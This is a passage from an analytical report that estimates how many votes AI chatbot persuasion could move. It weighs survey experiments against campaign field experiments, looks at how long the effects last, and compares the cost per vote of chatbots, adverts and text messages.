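The missing correlation is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the researchers compared only 15 versions of the chatbot in the first experiment and eight in the second. A correlation of 0.18 across eight points has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the second experiment alone could not rule out a strong relationship. A more useful result for elections is that attitudes changed mostly among people who did not yet support the cause, while signatures came mostly from people who already did. In the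 Nature experiment, chatbots likewise persuaded opponents and made supporters more likely to vote. An effect on petition-signing is therefore a better guide to mobilization than to vote switching, and it would be a mistake to count the 19.7 points as votes won from the other side.

Signing a petition also happens moments after the conversation and takes very little effort, whereas a vote may be weeks away. None of these experiments tracked how participants actually voted. Rand's team explained the experiment to participants before election day to avoid affecting their votes, so its evidence covers only what they said. The public records that Facebook's researchers used do not show whom people voted for. To measure switching in real votes, researchers would have to randomly assign chatbots to whole precincts and compare the official counts.

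### What is left after a month

Lin and colleagues surveyed their American participants again more than a month after the conversations, and 84 per cent responded. For each person, the researchers compared the change during the conversation with how much of it remained at the follow-up. Someone who had moved ten points on the preference scale was, on average, still 3.4 points from where they had started, which is the source of the one-third figure.

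This method counts every change in a participant's answer, including changes the chatbot's arguments didn't cause. Some participants may have revised their answers because typing made them think about the question again. If those revisions last longer than the ones the arguments produced, the estimate is too high. Lin and colleagues reply that only about eight minutes passed between the first two measurements, so outside events are unlikely to explain the pattern. Random assignment allows a stricter test, comparing the pro-Harris and pro-Trump groups directly at the follow-up. By then the gap between them was 26 per cent of its original size and too small to distinguish from zero. But this test easily misses effects that have shrunk, and it detected the lasting effect in only 41 per cent of the team's simulations.

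The effect on stated votes seems to have lasted somewhat better. Retention was 50 per cent for Harris votes and 63 per cent for Trump votes by the person-by-person method. It would be 37 and 43 per cent if everyone who skipped the follow-up had gone back to their original choice. In the stricter test, the gap in Harris's share was still 2.97 points, down from 3.06, while the gap in Trump's share had disappeared. Chance probably accounts for most of that difference, since there is no obvious reason for only one effect to last. When the two gaps are combined, a little over half of the original effect on Harris's lead was left. One third is a reasonable middle value for retention when the conversation is held a month before an election, and anything from a quarter to a half would be defensible. The large study in Science also found that between a third and a half of the effect on policy opinions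 was left after a month.

### What is left after ten months

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted the people who had argued about policy with AI models, canvassers and debaters. About two thirds of them (2,782) answered, typically ten months after their conversation. The AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 scale points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

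About a seventh of the AI models' effect thus remained, though the remaining effect could be anywhere from 0.4 to 3.3 points, or 3 to 26 per cent of the original. The researchers had not preregistered the follow-up, meaning they had not committed in advance to how they would analyse it. Still, an effect that is visible after ten months is hard to explain as politeness, because participants who had only said what the researchers wanted to hear would have little reason to repeat it so much later.

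Effects on behaviour may fade faster. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. A conversation with an AI model raised the average gift by 21 pence, and one with a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered the same people the same choice with another £1 and could no longer detect an effect of either kind of conversation. The comparison with voting is imperfect, since people who have already given may feel they have done their share. Even so, a chatbot that gets people to act right after a conversation may not affect what they do months later.

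The follow-ups suggest that most of the effect disappears early and the rest fades slowly. A third of the effect remained after one month. If it had kept shrinking by two thirds every month, less than 0.02% would have remained after ten months, rather than the seventh that did. The comparison is rough, because the one-month figure comes from American views of two presidential candidates and the ten-month figure comes from British views on policy. Effects on views of candidates may fade faster, since voters keep getting new information about them during a campaign.

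With those values, the table shows how many votes 50,000 conversations would still be worth on election day, depending on when they took place. It uses the before-and-after changes in stated votes, with 34 per cent of the change remaining after a month and 14 per cent after ten months. No follow-up measured how much remained after one day, so the first column assumes that nothing fades overnight and is an upper limit.

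| Effect of one conversation on stated votes | One day before | One month before | Ten months before |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.1 points (Harris, United States) | 1,070 | 360 | 150 |
| 5.0 points (Carney, Canada) | 2,500 | 850 | 350 |
| 7.2 points (Poilievre, Canada) | 3,600 | 1,220 | 500 |

These numbers don't account for any field discount or cancellation, and uncertainty about retention alone makes them imprecise. For the American row, a retention of a quarter to a half gives 270 to 530 votes after one month, and the margin of error around the ten-month result gives 30 to 270. If the effect is the same whenever the conversation takes place, one conversation on the eve of the election moves about as many votes as three held a month earlier or seven held the previous winter. That assumption may not hold, because voters still undecided in January may have firm opinions by November, and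 the Nature experiment took place about two months before election day.

### Repeated conversations

A campaign that wants its effect to last could talk to the same people again, but Hackenburg and colleagues leave it to future research whether the effects would build up. Many of their participants took part in several sessions, but each session within an experiment covered a different issue, so the design did not test what a second conversation on the same issue adds to the first.

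The answer makes a big difference. Suppose a chatbot talks to a voter once a month for ten months, and the last conversation takes place just before the election. In the least favourable case, each new conversation only restores what has faded since the previous one, and the total is the effect of a single conversation, about 2.1 points for Harris. In a more favourable case, each conversation has its full effect again, but two thirds of the accumulated total fades every month. The total then levels off at one and a half times the effect of one conversation, or 3.2 points:

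1 + 1/3 + 1/9 + 1/27 + … = 1.5

If the effect of each conversation instead fades as it did in the two follow-ups, losing two thirds of its size in the first month and then declining slowly to a seventh, old conversations still add to the total. Ten conversations would have two and a half to four times the effect of one, or roughly 5 to 9 points. Without any fading, the total would be 21 points. Claims that constant contact with a chatbot will gradually persuade voters depend on the effects fading roughly this slowly or not at all.

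A second conversation may add less than the first. In the search-engine experiment by Epstein and colleagues, the second and third exposures added less than the first. Checkable claims also seem to have diminishing returns. Going from about 12 claims per conversation to about 37 added 4.2 scale points, and across the experiments persuasion rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims, so each doubling added about the same amount. If that pattern held, a second conversation with another 37 new claims would double the total number of claims but add less than three points, compared with about 14 for the first. This assumes that claims spread over two conversations work like claims made in one, and that people remember the earlier ones. If they have forgotten them, the second conversation would do more, but mainly by restoring persuasion that had faded since the first.

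## What campaign field experiments show outside the laboratory

The chatbot experiments described so far took place in surveys, among people who had agreed to take part. A campaign has to persuade people who are busy with other things, usually support a party already, and also hear from the other side. Political scientists have studied that kind of persuasion since the 1940s and, more recently, have run many randomized experiments in real campaigns.

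The debate over campaign effects began with a panel study of the 1940 presidential election in Erie County, Ohio, in which Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues interviewed the same voters repeatedly. They found that the campaign mostly reinforced existing preferences and converted few voters. In 1960, Joseph Klapper reviewed the research on mass communication and concluded that its effects were minimal. Druckman (2022) writes in *A Framework for the Study of Persuasion* that this conclusion gave researchers little incentive to study persuasion further, and that research on it recovered only slowly.

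The political scientist John Zaller offered a different reading in 1996, that two opposing campaigns can each change many votes but leave the totals almost unchanged because their effects largely cancel. Polls of the whole electorate cannot easily settle that disagreement, but an experiment that randomly assigns individual voters can settle part of it. The treatment and control groups experience the same campaign, and an opponent cannot aim its replies at the treatment group without knowing who is in it. If one more contact changes votes, the treatment group should vote differently from the control group, however much the other side spends.

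### Forty-nine field experiments

Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 earlier studies of mail, phone calls, canvassing and adverts, and added nine of their own. They conclude that the best estimate of the effect on candidate choice in US general elections is zero. For contact in the last two months before election day, the average effect in the earlier studies was 0.13 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.29 to 0.55. That is one vote for about every 800 people contacted, or for every 175 at the upper end of the interval.

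The average depends heavily on one experiment with campaign mail, which carries about 70 per cent of the weight because it was much more precise than the others. Its estimate was 0.01 points. Without it, the average rises to roughly 0.4 points, with an interval from about −0.4 to 1.2. That average is still small, but for a campaign that contacts a million people, excluding the experiment raises the estimated effect from 1,300 votes to about 4,300.

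Mail is also a poor comparison for a chatbot. The nine new studies are a closer comparison because most of them tested conversations on the doorstep. In 2015 and 2016, Kalla and Broockman advised Working America, a canvassing organization, on how to test its work. The organization first recruited voters by mail for an online survey on many subjects, so that they would not connect the survey with the canvassing. Canvassers then visited them and delivered either a political message or an unrelated one. Because both groups got a visit, the researchers could compare the people in each group who answered the door. This gave an effect per conversation, which the chatbot experiments also measure.

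The political script also resembled a conversation with a chatbot. Canvassers asked voters which issue mattered most to them and which candidate they preferred, then explained the candidates' records on that issue. In four experiments that measured effects in the last two months of the 2016 campaign, these conversations changed support for the endorsed candidates by about −0.25 points (interval roughly −2.2 to 1.7). Including earlier studies of canvassing and phone calls, and some non-randomized comparisons, raises the estimate to 0.58 points (interval −0.50 to 1.66).

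Bad canvassing is unlikely to explain these results. The same organization raised support for its candidate by about 11 points in the 2015 Democratic primary for mayor of Philadelphia, and in North Carolina in 2016 it raised turnout by nearly two points, 43 per cent more than one would expect from earlier experiments. Inattention does not explain the results either, because these voters had answered the door and talked to somebody. The results are also not an artifact of survey answers, since experiments that randomized whole precincts and used the official vote count found an average effect of −0.02 points.

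Kalla and Broockman think that by the last weeks of a general election, voters have already heard most of what a campaign could tell them and have kept the parts they care about. Most voters agree with their party on the issues they have opinions about, so one more fact about a candidate rarely gives them a reason to switch. Turnout is easier to change. If 100 conversations with supporters bring out two additional voters, the margin changes by two votes, compared with about 1.2 votes if the same number of conversations with undecided or opposing voters produces 0.58 switches.

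### Early persuasion and late persuasion

Campaigns have had more success several months before a general election, but these gains disappear, and the same methods later seem to stop working. Kalla and Broockman found four campaigns in which researchers had measured the effect more than once. The figures below are percentage points of support.

| Campaign | Early contact, measured soon after | Same contact, measured later | Contact close to the election |
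| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mailers, state legislative races | 3.0 | −0.7 | 1.6 |
| Television adverts, Texas governor | 5.4 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| Canvassing, Ohio Senate race | 5.9 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Canvassing, Washington state special election | 5.8 | 1.9 | Not measured |

None of the numbers in the last two columns is distinguishable from zero. Each is uncertain by several points in either direction, so a single campaign is weak evidence, but all of the campaigns show the same pattern. The early figures may somewhat overstate the campaigns' effects. The Ohio row shows the Senate race, where canvassing worked in August, and leaves out the presidential race, where the same canvassers moved support by only about half a point.

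In the Texas experiment of January 2006, Governor Rick Perry's re-election campaign let researchers choose at random when its television adverts would start in 18 media markets (the areas that local stations serve) and how often they would run. *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues, 2011) reports the results, which were measured through short phone interviews with about 1,000 registered voters a day. According to J-PAL's *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, Perry's standing was 4.73 points better in the weeks when the adverts ran, slightly less than the figure in the table. The adverts' effect on opinion the following week was −0.17 points.

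J-PAL also calculates that shifting opinion by five points in an electorate of 14 million means persuading 700,000 people. At about 3 million dollars a week, that costs less than five dollars a vote. The calculation needs no separate term for reach because the interviewers phoned voters in general, including those who never saw the adverts. But almost none of the effect remained after a week, so the same 3 million dollars would buy almost no votes at an election held a week later.

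Saving the money for the final week seems to work much less well than one would hope. The Texas adverts had an effect of only 1.2 points when they ran closer to the election (last column of the table). Chatbots have the same problem, because a conversation on the eve of the election reaches people who have mostly made up their minds.

Gerber and colleagues attribute the rapid fading to priming, in which an advert briefly brings certain thoughts to mind, such as pride in Texas, without changing what people believe. In the alternative model, people update a running impression of the candidate and keep it after forgetting the advert. Perry's main advert contained sweeping landscapes and little information, so it is unsurprising that its effect did not last. A chatbot that gives somebody a new fact might have a longer-lasting effect.

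### Where campaigns do persuade

Persuasion works better when there is no party label to follow. In ballot-measure campaigns, where people vote directly on a law, Kalla and Broockman found an average effect of 3.2 points, with an interval from 1.4 to 5.0. They also describe the effect in primaries as clear, but the average there was 4.5 points with an interval from −1.4 to 10.4, which includes zero. In the Philadelphia primary, the estimate was still nine points in the last week of the campaign, about four fifths of the original effect, but it is also imprecise.

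A few campaigns have won votes close to a general election as well. Before the 2008 Senate election in Oregon, an abortion-rights group surveyed voters and wrote only to those who shared its position. Many of them were unaware that the Republican senator did not consistently agree with them. The letters corrected this misunderstanding and moved the vote by 3.9 points. In North Carolina in 2016, canvassers left flyers about the Republican governor's support for a law that restricted which bathrooms transgender people could use. The flyers seemed to win over Black voters and put off white ones, so the canvassing organization removed many white voters from its lists.

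Both campaigns needed an unpopular position to attack and a way of finding the right voters. Working America found some of these voters by experiment. In the late summer and early autumn of 2016, it tested its message on a broad group, then concentrated on the kinds of people who had responded. Kalla and Broockman (2017) write in a short summary for campaigns that in one state this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than targeting by polls and intuition would have. They also warn in the full paper that the successes close to election day could be flukes, since a few experiments out of dozens will look successful by chance.

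These exceptions matter for chatbots because the expensive part was finding out what each voter thought. Kalla and Broockman doubt that campaigns could use the Oregon method widely, since most voters do not answer surveys. A chatbot can ask during the conversation and then choose its argument, which makes targeting cheap among people willing to talk, though those who ignore surveys may well ignore chatbots too. The method also requires that the voter has a mistaken belief worth correcting, which is less likely when both candidates are already famous.

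### Advertising and vote shares

Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, tested 49 adverts from the 2016 presidential campaign on 34,000 Americans. Between March and November, they ran 59 experiments in which people watched either campaign adverts or a car insurance advert and then answered questions. On average, a campaign advert moved vote choice by 0.7 percentage points in the intended direction, an effect not distinguishable from zero. It also moved the candidate's rating by 0.05 on a five-point scale, which was large enough to detect in a sample of that size.

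The effects varied little between Democrats, Republicans and independents, or between attack adverts and positive ones. This makes it less likely that a small average hides a large group of highly persuadable people. Viewers in battleground states, who see far more political advertising, responded about as much as viewers elsewhere. If people became immune after the first few dozen adverts, they should have responded less.

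Field experiments with online adverts have also found little effect. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) tested adverts that were shown more than 1.1 million times and compared the Democratic share of the official vote between precincts. They estimated a small effect fairly precisely. Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) reported a much larger experiment, which covered two million voters in five battleground states in 2020. They found that eight months of social media advertising against Donald Trump did not change turnout on average. Turnout rose by about 0.4 points among people who leaned toward Joe Biden and fell by about 0.3 points among those who leaned toward Trump. Like the Facebook experiments, this one measured turnout, not vote switching.

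Evidence that advertising moves votes comes mainly from television and from comparing neighbouring counties. American stations broadcast to fixed media markets, so people in two similar counties on either side of a market's border can see very different numbers of political adverts. Spenkuch and Toniatti (2018), in *Political Advertising and Election Results*, used these borders to study the presidential campaigns of 2004 to 2012. When one party's advertising advantage grew by one standard deviation, a measure of how much the advantage typically varies, its lead grew by about half a percentage point. Total advertising had almost no effect on how many people voted.

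Estimates of how much advertising changes votes depend heavily on the comparison used. Campaigns advertise more where they expect to do well, and in a simple comparison of counties in the presidential elections from 2000 to 2016, 100 additional airings appear to raise vote share by 0.16 points. Comparing neighbouring counties across a border, and allowing for how each county usually votes, reduces the estimate to about 0.02 points. Multiplying the first estimate by the size of the electorate would overstate the number of votes moved about ninefold.

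Airing an ad one more time has two to four times as much effect in elections for governor, the Senate and the House of Representatives as in presidential elections, and 10 to 19 times as much in elections for lesser state offices, such as treasurer. Voters know less about these candidates than about presidential candidates. In one large survey, nearly half of respondents could not say how liberal or conservative their House candidates were, and a voter with no opinion of a candidate has fewer existing beliefs to revise. Chatbots likewise had small effects on the choice between Harris and Trump and much larger effects on the Massachusetts ballot measure.

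Researchers disagree about whether the adverts work by persuading voters or by changing who turns out, but persuasion better explains most of the effect. Spenkuch and Toniatti found signs that advertising changes which party's supporters turn out. If that were the main explanation, an advert that brought Democrats to the polls for the presidential race should also help Democrats running for other offices on the same ballot. There was little sign of this across more than 4,500 races between 2000 and 2018. Turnout also doesn't easily explain why the effect differs between well-known and obscure offices, since someone who turns out can vote in every race.

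These results conflict less than they seem to with the near-zero average from the field experiments, because an experiment usually measures the effect of one more letter, call or visit, while the county comparisons measure the effect of hundreds or thousands of airings. Kalla and Broockman accept that many contacts, each with an effect too small to detect, could together have a meaningful effect.

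### Working out a field discount

Calculating a field discount requires two effects in the same unit, here per person reached:

field discount = effect per person reached in the field ÷ effect per person reached in the survey

The studies above allow only a rough comparison of survey and field effects, because they do not fully match on message, type of participant, question and delay. An advert moved vote choice by 0.7 points in the survey experiments of Coppock and colleagues. In the field, Kalla and Broockman estimated that impersonal contact, such as mail and adverts, had an effect of 0.28 points when it came within two months of the election. The field effect is therefore 40 per cent of the survey effect, or 19 per cent using Kalla and Broockman's overall average of 0.13 points.

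The uncertainty is much wider than the gap between those two answers. The interval for impersonal contact runs from −0.27 to 0.83 points, so the discount could be anywhere from below zero to 119 per cent, even if the survey figure were exactly right. The survey figure is also uncertain, with an interval from about −0.7 to 2.1 points. If the true value were 2.1, the discount would be 13 per cent rather than 40. The median of 14 per cent from the survey of academics and campaign practitioners is consistent with these numbers, but so is a figure three times as high.

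Part of the discount is due to fading, because the survey experiments measured opinion minutes after people watched, while many field studies measured it days or weeks later or used the election result. If about a third of an effect normally remains by the time of the field measurement, a ratio of 19 per cent means that the field effect is about 56 per cent of the survey effect once fading is removed. A ratio of 40 per cent would leave no discount. Because the original ratio already includes fading, applying a separate retention term to it would count fading twice.

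A related mistake is to compare a survey result for chatbots with a field result for everything else. Vargiu and Nai suggest that AI persuasion operates on a different scale from advertising, but they take the size of the advertising effect from field experiments. The 2.1 points that a chatbot won for Harris are 16 times the field average of 0.13 points, but only three times the 0.7 points for an advert in a survey. The 1.4 points won for Trump are twice the survey figure for an advert. The chatbot effects are still larger, but they took about eight minutes of each person's time.

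In the invented state, where 50,000 people each talk to a chatbot, the advertising ratios of 19 and 40 per cent would reduce Harris's 2.1 points to about 0.4 to 0.85 points, or between 200 and 430 votes. The doorstep experiments provide a check, and their results need no discount because they come from conversations in ordinary life. Their average of 0.58 points would give 290 votes, with a range from a loss of 250 to a gain of 830. The two methods have different weaknesses, so it is somewhat reassuring that both produce a few hundred votes rather than the 2,000 in the original example.

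### Canvassers and chatbots

How far this record applies to AI depends on why earlier campaigns failed to persuade people. If voters were not listening, a chatbot that holds their attention should do better. If they were listening but party loyalty made them unwilling to change their minds, a chatbot should do little better than a canvasser. The doorstep experiments support the second explanation, at least for the last weeks of a general election.

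Druckman adds a third possibility, that the message was not very good. Researchers often assume that persuasion failed because people were defending their side, but a voter who sincerely wants to be accurate will also reject an argument that is weak or contains nothing new. A better persuader would help with that voter, but not with one who is defending a side. AI could plausibly get different results from past campaigns for this reason, since language models produced far more checkable claims than professional canvassers did and changed more minds on policy. There is much less evidence that better arguments help when the subject is a candidate.

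The American chatbot result looks less exceptional given its timing. The Ohio canvassers ran their August experiment from 27 August to 9 September 2016, almost exactly the same point in the campaign as the Harris and Trump chatbots eight years later. Their immediate effect on the Senate race was 5.9 points, more than any chatbot achieved in the presidential race, but it had vanished by election day. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the chatbot effect remained more than a month later, but they measured it before the final weeks of the campaign, so we don't know whether it lasted until election day.

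The best argument against extending the results of past field experiments to chatbots is that few of them involved long or deep conversations. Measured by statistical precision, there is about four times as much evidence on impersonal contact as on canvassing and phone calls. One of the clearest cases of a conversation that worked comes from Broockman and Kalla, the same researchers who put the effect of campaign contact at zero. In *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016), they reported that canvassers who talked to people for about ten minutes, and encouraged them to consider the perspective of others, reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months.

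The two findings are compatible because the successful conversations were not about candidates. A voter can become more sympathetic to transgender people and still vote for the same party. The canvassers also asked people to reflect on their own experience, whereas chatbots were most persuasive when they gave people facts. The experiment is good evidence that a ten-minute conversation can have a lasting effect on attitudes, but weaker evidence that it can change a vote for president.

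The doorstep results are also consistent with chatbots moving votes. A chatbot effect of 2.1 points that falls to 0.7 by election day is well inside the interval for personal contact, which reaches 1.66. The canvassing record makes an average effect of four or five points on election day unlikely in a presidential race, but an effect of that size would be unremarkable in primaries, referendums and little-known contests.

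### Minimal effects in a close race

A minimal effect on voters can still matter to a candidate. If a campaign in the invented state contacted all 5 million voters, an effect of 0.13 points would give it 6,500 votes. If those votes all came from the other leading candidate, the margin would change by 13,000, although only about one voter in 770 had switched. If the campaign contacted only one per cent of voters, it would gain 65 votes.

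In presidential races, county comparisons imply that television advertising costs about $365 per vote, so a $10 million spending advantage in one state is worth around 27,000 votes. That would have been enough to change the result in Michigan or Wisconsin in 2016. This estimate assumes that the opponent does not match the spending, though opponents usually try to.

Spenkuch applied the same reasoning to Florida in 2000, where George W. Bush's campaign ran twice as many adverts as Al Gore's. He says in Pavlus's *To Rally Your Base, Buy Air Time* that with equal advertising, Bush would have lost about 2 per cent of the vote relative to Gore, and with it the presidency. This is an extrapolation, since the published study covers later elections. But Bush won Florida by only 537 votes, so 269 voters switching from Bush to Gore would have changed the result. Nearly 6 million people voted in the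 state, so 2 per cent is around 120,000 votes, and Gore would still have won if the estimate were 200 times too high.

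## How many voters a campaign can reach with a chatbot, and at what cost

A campaign that contacts every voter can win thousands of votes even if its effect on each person is very small. A chatbot may have more effect on each person than a letter or an advert, but people have to be willing to talk to it. Researchers who offered people a dollar to chat, and a firm that texted voters for campaigns in 2026, both got roughly one conversation per hundred attempts.

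### Why reach varies more than persuasiveness

Most studies of digital persuasion measure how much a message persuades the people who are shown it, but not how many people would see it outside the study. In *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, published in December 2025, Tappin argues that this omission matters because audience size varies far more than persuasiveness does.

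Suppose a campaign makes two videos. The first is unusually good and wins three votes for every hundred viewers, but only 10,000 people watch it, so it wins 300 votes. The second wins one vote for every hundred viewers, but a million people watch it, so it wins 10,000 votes, as many as the first video had viewers.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum, which makes it easier to compare the two sources of variation:

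log(votes moved) = log(reach) + log(per-person effect)

If reach typically varies by a factor of 100 between messages, the effect varies by a factor of three, and the two are unrelated, then reach accounts for about 95 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of votes moved. This share is calculated as (log 100)² ÷ [(log 100)² + (log 3)²].

Persuasiveness can realistically differ by a factor of three, which is roughly the gap between AI models and ordinary members of the public in the British experiments on policy. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 1,149 studies that compared two forms of a message, such as a story and a plain argument. The typical difference was a correlation of about 0.10, or around a fifth of a standard deviation, and the form that did better on average could easily do worse in the next study.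 The review supports Tappin's argument only indirectly, because it measured differences and his argument is about ratios. If one version moves people by a tenth of a standard deviation and another by three tenths, the difference is small but the second is three times as persuasive, though that is still far less than a hundred times.

Audience sizes are much more unequal. Guinaudeau (2025) analysed a large random sample of American TikTok videos from October 2024 and October 2025. Political videos made up 1 per cent of the content and 3 per cent of what people watched, so the average political video was watched about three times as much as the average video on other subjects. But attention was extremely concentrated on a small number of producers.

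Reaching more voters doesn't help a campaign if its message has no effect. R Street Institute's *How Much Do Re-shares on Social Media Change Beliefs or Opinions?* summarizes a study of Facebook during the 2020 US election by Guess, Malhotra, Pan and 26 other researchers. They found that re-shared posts may get more exposure and reactions without significantly changing political beliefs. The study interviewed 7,730 users, too few to rule out an effect of a few tenths of a percentage point, which could still add up to many votes across a large enough audience.

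Reach and persuasiveness may also be related. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) describes a field experiment during the 2024 US elections in which Americans followed progressive-minded creators. Those who seldom discussed politics seemed more persuasive per video, probably because viewers trusted them more, while those who discussed it most of the time made up for this by posting more political videos. These analyses were exploratory, but if they are right, a creator who posts more political videos to get more exposure may lose some of the trust that made each video persuasive.

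Tappin's comparison also holds better within one contest than between contests. The gap between opposing chatbots was about eight times as large on the Massachusetts ballot measure as in the presidential race. A funder could therefore gain as much by choosing an obscure contest as by reaching eight times as many people.

Campaigns can rewrite a message whenever they like, but they cannot decide that a million people will watch it. Doubling either the message's average effect or the number of people it reaches doubles the votes gained, so the sensible choice depends on which is cheaper to double. For a chatbot, reach is more expensive to double. A video can spread at almost no extra cost, but each additional chatbot conversation requires another person to give up several minutes, unless that person already uses a general-purpose assistant.

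### Two experiments and three ways of finding an audience

Chen and colleagues tried to measure what this costs. Like Zaller, they divide persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it, and they criticize earlier research on language models for studying only acceptance. Their own two survey experiments cover acceptance. The abstract reports 10,417 participants, but the counts for the two experiments add up to 10,465.

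In the first, 5,198 people took part through Prolific, a website that pays survey participants. Some discussed college fees for undocumented immigrants with Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which followed instructions based on training materials for canvassers. Others watched a three-minute video in which a teacher argued for the same policy, and a control group watched something unrelated. The researchers chose the teacher's video because it had worked very well in an earlier study.

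The video and the chatbot were about equally persuasive. Each produced an immediate rise of about 13 percentage points in support for letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower fees that state residents pay. Five weeks later, when 3,412 of the participants answered again, the effect was about 5 points. A larger share of the effect, about 57 per cent for the chatbot, remained on an average of three immigration questions, measured in scale points.

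Campaigns rarely get three minutes of a voter's time, so the second experiment used real campaign adverts lasting 30 to 60 seconds. It also used a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each of the 5,267 participants considered one of three policies: the same college fees policy, which toilets transgender people may use, or the minimum wage. On average, the chatbot and the adverts changed the share of supporters by almost the same amount. The adverts moved the average rating slightly more, by 0.06 of a point on a five-point scale.

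The researchers tried three ways of starting conversations to find out what each cost. They first paid for adverts on Meta's platforms that invited people to talk to a chatbot. These cost $199.74 and led to 55 conversations in which the person wrote at least one message, or $3.68 per conversation including about five cents of computing. The second set of adverts offered people a dollar to take part. It cost $96.35, plus $168 in gift cards, and led to 102 conversations at $2.64 each. The third method was recruiting through Prolific, where a conversation cost about $2.39, including the participant's pay and the website's fee.

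For comparison, they looked at YouTube adverts that viewers cannot skip. Campaign practitioners told them that these cost around $50 per thousand views in 2024, or five cents a view. The cost per vote then follows from a division:

cost per vote = cost per view or conversation ÷ effect that lasts

A lasting effect of five percentage points means one new supporter for every 20 conversations, which cost $48 on Prolific. On Meta, a new supporter costs $53 with the one-dollar payment and $74 without it. For the adverts, Chen and colleagues kept only 1 per cent of the five-point effect to allow for inattention outside a survey, so one new supporter takes 2,000 views, which cost $100. The "votes" in these estimates are supporters of a single immigration policy, because the five-point effect comes from the first experiment.

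Nearly all of the $3.68 cost of an unpaid conversation on Meta went on finding the participant, and less than 2 per cent went on running the chatbot. A campaign that has to advertise for every participant therefore still pays dollars per conversation, even though language models have made the conversation itself almost free.

The $53 figure is also a little too low. It includes 29 people who wrote one message and stopped, whereas the estimate of how many people such adverts could reach counts only the 73 who wrote at least two. Counting only those 73 in both calculations raises the cost to $73 per vote.

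### The limits on scale

Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States. A chatbot that talked to all of them would gain about 5,500 supporters. The invented state's proportional share of those users would be only about 3,700.

Meta's audience is much larger. The earlier estimate of 57,000 votes assumes that 130 million adults would see the paid advert and respond as people did in the trial. Because the estimate is based on only 73 actual conversations, chance alone could put the figure anywhere from about 44,000 to 71,000. Chen and colleagues suspect that a campaign would do worse, because a university ran the adverts and people tend to respond more readily to universities than to other organizations.

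At the prices they paid, the whole exercise would cost about $4.2 million, which is very little in an election cycle that cost more than $15 billion. The total is low not because money is short but because most people who saw the advert did not want to talk to a chatbot, even for a dollar. A campaign could show them the advert again, so 57,000 is not a strict ceiling, but people who have already ignored it are presumably harder to interest.

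If a campaign in the invented state showed the advert to all 5 million voters, the same response rate would produce about 44,000 conversations, close to the 50,000 in the original example. These methods all fell far short of reaching 20 per cent of voters, the alternative assumption for a chatbot's reach.

### Treating adverts and chatbots alike

Chatbots cost less than adverts in the published comparison only because Chen and colleagues counted 1 per cent of the adverts' effect and all of the chatbots' effect. They discounted adverts so heavily because real campaigns often have minimal effects and experts tend to overestimate persuasion. Both are good reasons, but they also apply to chatbots.

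The costs in the last column below are this report's own calculations. They use the paper's prices and five-point effect, both from May 2025, and apply the experts' median answer of 14 per cent to every method.

| Method | Cost per view or conversation | Published cost per vote | Cost per vote with a 14 per cent field discount |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unskippable YouTube advert | $0.05 | $100 | $7 |
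| Chatbot, people recruited on Prolific | $2.39 | $48 | $341 |
| Chatbot, Meta advert offering $1 | $2.64 | $53 | $377 |
| Chatbot, Meta advert without payment | $3.68 | $74 | $526 |

Applying the same discount to both methods does not change which is cheaper. A conversation on Prolific costs 48 times as much as a view of an advert and was about equally persuasive in these experiments, so each supporter gained costs about 48 times as much. The 14 per cent figure includes a day of fading, so every cost in the last column is slightly too high.

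The discount should probably be smaller for chatbots than for adverts, because someone typing replies is more attentive than someone waiting for a video to start. If chatbots have half their measured effect in ordinary life, a vote gained through Prolific costs about $96. Even with no discount it costs $48, nearly seven times the $7 for adverts. Chatbots are cheaper per vote only if adverts retain less than about 2 per cent of their effect.

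The cost per vote also depends on the price of adverts. Unskippable YouTube adverts cost $2.70 to $8.10 per thousand views according to Google, far below the $50 that practitioners reported. At Google's prices, adverts would cost $5 to $16 per vote even if they kept only 1 per cent of their effect. The $50 price may be closer to what campaigns pay, since prices usually rise when many campaigns compete for viewers just before an election.

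Later evidence is more favourable to chatbots. In the 2026 benchmark by Chen, Kalla and Le, a conversation had 1.5 to 2.3 times the effect of a campaign video. If these ratios also hold for lasting effects, the cost gap shrinks from 48 times to between 21 and 32 times. To match adverts at $7 per vote, a conversation at Prolific's price would need a lasting effect of about 33 points.

However, $7 is unrealistically low for a vote in a presidential election, where television advertising costs about $365 per vote according to county comparisons. This is mainly because an effect on policy support is a poor guide to votes for a candidate. In the 2016 survey experiments, an advert moved vote choice by about 0.7 points, though this could easily be due to chance. Counting only 14 per cent of that effect, a vote costs about $50 the day after the advert, and more by election day. If a chatbot gains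 Harris 2.1 points and a third of that gain remains after a month, a vote costs about $340 at Prolific's price, before any field discount. So there is no good evidence that chatbots win votes in a presidential race more cheaply than the advertising that campaigns already buy.

### Text messages in the 2026 midterms

A campaign that already has voters' phone numbers can text them instead of advertising for participants. In the 2018 midterms, campaigns sent hundreds of millions of texts, usually through volunteers who pressed "send" on each one. Tech for Campaigns, a network of technology workers who help Democrats, later matched the numbers it had texted for 25 candidates with voting records. According to BuzzFeed News' *All Those Texts You Receive From Political Campaigns Actually Work*, people who got a text were 1 per cent more likely to vote than people who did not.

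That result is weak evidence because it came from a simple comparison, not a randomized experiment. Turnout was nearly 8 per cent higher among texted voters aged 27 to 50 but about 1 per cent lower among those aged 66 to 72, and differences in who got texts explain this pattern more easily than the texts themselves do. In Facebook's randomized experiment, a message raised turnout by only 0.39 percentage points.

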